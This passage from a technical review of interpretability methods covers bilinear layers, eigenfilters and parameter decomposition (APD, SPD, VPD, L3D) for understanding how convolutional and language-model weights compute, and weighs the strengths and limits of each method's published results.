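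Features probably wouldn't fix the component of mixed3b 345, because its high-low frequency detectors are already fairly clean neurons, each with its own direction. If an autoencoder kept them as separate features, both kinds would still excite the boundary detector in the same places, and one-sided NMF would still group them. *Uncovering Branch specialization* describes a similar circuit, in which mixed4b features for animals facing left and animals facing right both lead to a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c. Separating such inputs requires information that the weights don't contain, namely that the inputs are active on different images.

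Factoring weights between features has other drawbacks. If both layers had eight times as many features as channels, there would be 64 times as many weights. The features also depend on the images and the penalty used in training, and they leave part of the activations unexplained. Their directions can also overlap. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.3, a neuron whose weights match the first exactly also has a weight of 0.3 from the second, whether or not the network uses that weight.

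### How a ReLU mixes components

The effect of a ReLU is easy to follow for individual neurons but not for individual components. For example, in a layer with two neurons and two components, A and B, one unit of A might add 1 to both neurons, while one unit of B adds 1 to the first neuron and subtracts 1 from the second.

| Amounts of A and B | Neurons before the ReLU | Neurons after the ReLU | Amounts of A and B afterwards |
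|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 2 | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 1.5 and 1.5 |

In the second row, the layer receives only B, but its output contains equal amounts of A and B. The third row combines the inputs of the first two, but its output isn't the sum of their outputs, which would be 2 and 1. So following A through the layer requires knowing how much B is present. The neuron basis doesn't have this problem, because the first neuron's output depends only on its own input.

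High-low frequency detectors have a milder version of this problem. The contributions of the HF-factor and the LF-factor add up before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the effect of the HF-factor depends on the LF-factor, because strong enough inhibition from one hides excitation from the other.

### Bilinear layers

One way around the problem is to build networks without ReLUs. A neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them:

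$$y=(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$$

Suppose the input has two numbers, the texture on the left, $x_1$, and on the right, $x_2$. With $w=(1,1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$, the neuron multiplies the total texture by the left-right difference, which gives

$$y=(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$$

The right-hand side is easier to read because texture on the left excites the neuron, texture on the right inhibits it, and the two effects add exactly, however much of each texture is present.

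An eigendecomposition finds this form for any bilinear neuron. Since the output is quadratic in the input, one can write it with a symmetric matrix $Q$ and split that matrix into orthogonal patterns:

$$y=x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(f_i\cdot x)^2,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\big(wv^{\top}+vw^{\top}\big)$$

Each $f_i$ is an eigenvector and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. Patterns with positive eigenvalues raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. Unlike the components in the ReLU example, these eigenvectors account for the non-linear step as well as the weights. But squaring removes the sign, so an eigenvector's contribution to the output is the same for a pattern and its negative.

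In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) extended this to convolutions, where $x$ is a flattened patch. They call the eigenvectors eigenfilters because each has the shape of a complete filter. To analyze a mix of output channels, they add the channels' matrices in the same proportions and decompose the result.

In one study, researchers replaced the ReLU layers in a simplified version of IMPALA, a standard network for game-playing agents, with bilinear ones and trained both versions on four video games. The bilinear version performed as well as the original and sometimes better. This is encouraging, but they used only the easy levels, and each bilinear convolution needs two kernels where the original needs one.

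Their main example is an agent that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They trained a linear probe to predict from a layer's activations whether there was cheese at one location. The probe has a weight for every channel and position, so they unfolded the weights into a table and used SVD to find the most important mix of channels. This mix explained 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 mixes to explain 90%. They then decomposed the preceding bilinear layer towards the top mix. The leading positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded elsewhere. The leading negative eigenfilter offset much of the response elsewhere without erasing the response at the cheese.

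The ablations support the method less than they seem to. Keeping two eigenfilters per output channel restored the agent's full performance, but this removes nothing, because each channel's matrix $Q$ is built from only two vectors and so has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. The ablation of the final fully connected layer is more informative. Keeping one eigenvector per action preserved a success rate near 100%, even though many of the discarded eigenvectors had sizeable eigenvalues. Neither ablation removes the cheese eigenfilters, so neither tests whether the agent relies on them.

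Oozeer and colleagues also had trouble interpreting eigenfilters without data. They started from a probe because the inputs that most strongly activated an eigenfilter tended to be uninformative. They didn't study how to handle pooling or batch normalization (a step that rescales activations), which are both common in convolutional networks.

### Several bilinear layers at once

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) studies networks made entirely of bilinear layers. Stacking these layers gives a polynomial, of degree up to eight for three layers. The networks weren't convolutional and classified greyscale photographs of house-number digits.

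The abstract says that accuracy equals that of ordinary networks, but the detailed results show a small cost:

| Layers | Bilinear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

They gained a way to decompose all the layers together. Their algorithm first rewrites the network so that the earlier layers neither stretch nor shrink signals, then finds the directions at each connection between layers that contribute most to the network as a whole. In the three-layer network, they could discard about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

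They compared this with applying SVD to each layer separately. The table gives the effective number of dimensions at each connection, a measure of how many directions carry most of the weight:

| Connection, from input to output | SVD of each layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The network is far simpler than one would expect from its individual layers, presumably because a layer's weights include many directions that the rest of the network hardly uses. This is a concern for methods that factor one layer at a time, because a component can be among the largest in its layer and still contribute little to the output. No measure of fit to that layer's weights would reveal this. The comparison involves a single small network, so it is unknown how far this applies to large convolutional networks.

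The simplification also made the network easier to interpret. About 90% of the weight in the first two layers' interactions involved a constant input, so these layers were close to linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the most important eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels, where it resembled a typical example of that digit.

Bilinear layers allow an exact analysis of the non-linear step, but only in networks trained with them, so they can't be used to explain an existing network such as InceptionV1. Their eigenvectors are also orthogonal, like singular vectors, so they may not match the network's features.

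### Components judged by their effect on the output

Stacking related neurons or factoring a whole layer gives the neurons shared components, but neither connects one layer with another.

Parameter decomposition looks for components that add up to all the weights of a network. Only a few of these components should be necessary to produce the network's output on any one input. A component, whatever its size, is thus a part of the network that is necessary for only some inputs.

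*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and tested it on three toy models. Every component in APD is as large as the original network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains them to reproduce the original output. It also encourages the components to have low rank.

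*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists the practical problems with this method. A hundred components take a hundred times as much memory as the network, gradients are often a poor guide to which components matter, and the results are very sensitive to how many components one keeps per input.

Their own method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into products of two vectors, called subcomponents:

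$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}$$

This looks like SVD, but the vectors needn't be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. For each input $x$, a small auxiliary network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and runs the network with the altered weights. Training rewards outputs that match the original network's and penalizes high values of $g_c(x)$. Therefore, $g_c(x)$ can be zero only if the output stays close to the original however much of the subcomponent is removed.

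Removing random amounts reveals subcomponents that cancel each other. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 5 and −5 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed them together could classify both as unnecessary. Removing only half of the first changes the output by 2.5, so SPD has to treat them as important. One-sided NMF has no such safeguard against pairs of components that largely cancel.

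### Results on toy models

The simplest test is a network that compresses five input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its 2×5 weight matrix has one column per feature. SVD can return at most two components, too few to give each feature its own. SPD started with 20 subcomponents and ended with five of noticeable size, one for each column. Their directions matched the columns almost perfectly, and their lengths averaged 99.3% of the columns' lengths, compared with about 90% for APD. SPD worked equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.

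Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two steps of the same network. SPD split this matrix into two subcomponents, the minimum for a rank-two matrix, and still found the five columns. A sparse autoencoder or a similar method can divide such a layer into finer and finer features as its dictionary grows. The number of subcomponents can't grow in this way because they have to add up to the original weights.

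A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that computes 100 functions, one for each input feature. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the weights leading into the neurons, one per function. It treated the weights leading out of the neurons as a single block that the network always uses. APD had split that block into about 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the split to a poorly chosen setting in APD, and they are probably right, since SPD reproduces the original computation more closely. But they were originally unsure of the correct answer for those weights, so the toy model is a less independent test than it appears.

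SPD's results also depend on the size of its penalty on importance. If the penalty is too low, several subcomponents respond to the same feature, and if it is too high, the block of outgoing weights splits into too many pieces. The researcher no longer chooses the number of components directly, but choosing the penalty has a similar effect.

### A language model, and the boundary detector again

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), tries random removals and also searches for those that damage the output most.

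Another change concerns the kind of mixing that occurs in mixed3b 345. Suppose a boundary detector responds to one pattern on images with texture on the left and another on images with texture on the right. A single subcomponent can contain both patterns because both feed the same neuron. Splitting it in two doesn't lower the penalty in SPD, since each image needs one subcomponent either way.

VPD adds a penalty for each use of a subcomponent, which rises with how often the subcomponent is used. If a fully important subcomponent is used $n$ times in a batch, each use adds $\log_2(1+n)$ to the penalty. With 1,000 images of each kind, a combined subcomponent adds $2000\times\log_2 2001\approx 21{,}900$, and two separate ones add a total of $2\times1000\times\log_2 1001\approx 19{,}900$. The penalty is about 9% lower for the split, so training should favour it. But Bushnaq and colleagues saw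 signs that some subcomponents in the language model still took part in two unrelated computations.

The decomposition has about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the researchers found that most of them respond to coherent kinds of text. The model needs an average of 205 for each token (a word or part of a word). The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in use. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

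| Subcomponents in use | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The full set of subcomponents reproduces the model well, but the few that supposedly suffice for each token perform like a much less trained model. The decomposition is also fragile under a search for harmful removals. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but a divergence this large means that some combinations of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents can do a lot of damage.

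The method only partly provides a shared description of the whole network. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix. The researchers developed a way to group subcomponents across matrices but rarely used it, and mostly traced connections between individual subcomponents instead. It is also unclear whether the method scales. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, claims that VPD's results on larger models are uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing the weights.

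### Parameter decomposition in convolutional networks

No published study appears to have applied APD, SPD or VPD to a convolutional network. The closest work is *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), which introduces L3D, a method that decomposes gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) calls this the main difference from APD and SPD, which reconstruct the weights.

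L3D compares the network's output for each input with its output for another, randomly chosen input, and computes the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of directions in weight space such that each gradient is approximately a combination of a few of them. *Visualizing Weights* similarly suggests factoring gradients over many examples, but with respect to activations rather than weights. Chrisman and colleagues use a Tucker decomposition to limit the rank of L3D's directions and keep them manageable.

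Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to one block in the middle of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier, using 100 directions. The reconstruction error was 23%, lower than the 40% for a block of a small language model. But about 40% of the directions were never used, and many of the others seemed harder to interpret than those in the language model. Some mainly affected photographs of certain animal faces, colours, backgrounds or objects. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary and lightly tuned. They judged each direction by the photographs it affected most, and suggest that finding the relevant pixels might reveal shapes that aren't obvious from whole photographs.

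The directions from L3D show how changing the weights would change the output, so they may be useful for adjusting a network. Because they needn't add up to the weights, they don't give a complete list of the network's parts.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) works at a larger scale, but with neurons' contributions to the output. It estimates how much each channel in ResNet-50 contributes to the network's top prediction for each of 50,000 photographs. The resulting table of channels by photographs can show which channels matter together. But the method adds up each channel's contributions over the whole image, so the table doesn't show where in the image they came from. The method also doesn't explain how the weights produce them.

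To apply SPD or VPD to a convolutional layer, a researcher would have to choose how to unfold its weights into a matrix. The natural choice is output channels by everything else. As in SVD, each input vector $v_c$ would then be a complete filter, and the researcher would still have to split it into channel and spatial factors. But parameter decomposition could supply better filters to factor, such as separate ones for the two directions in a boundary detector.
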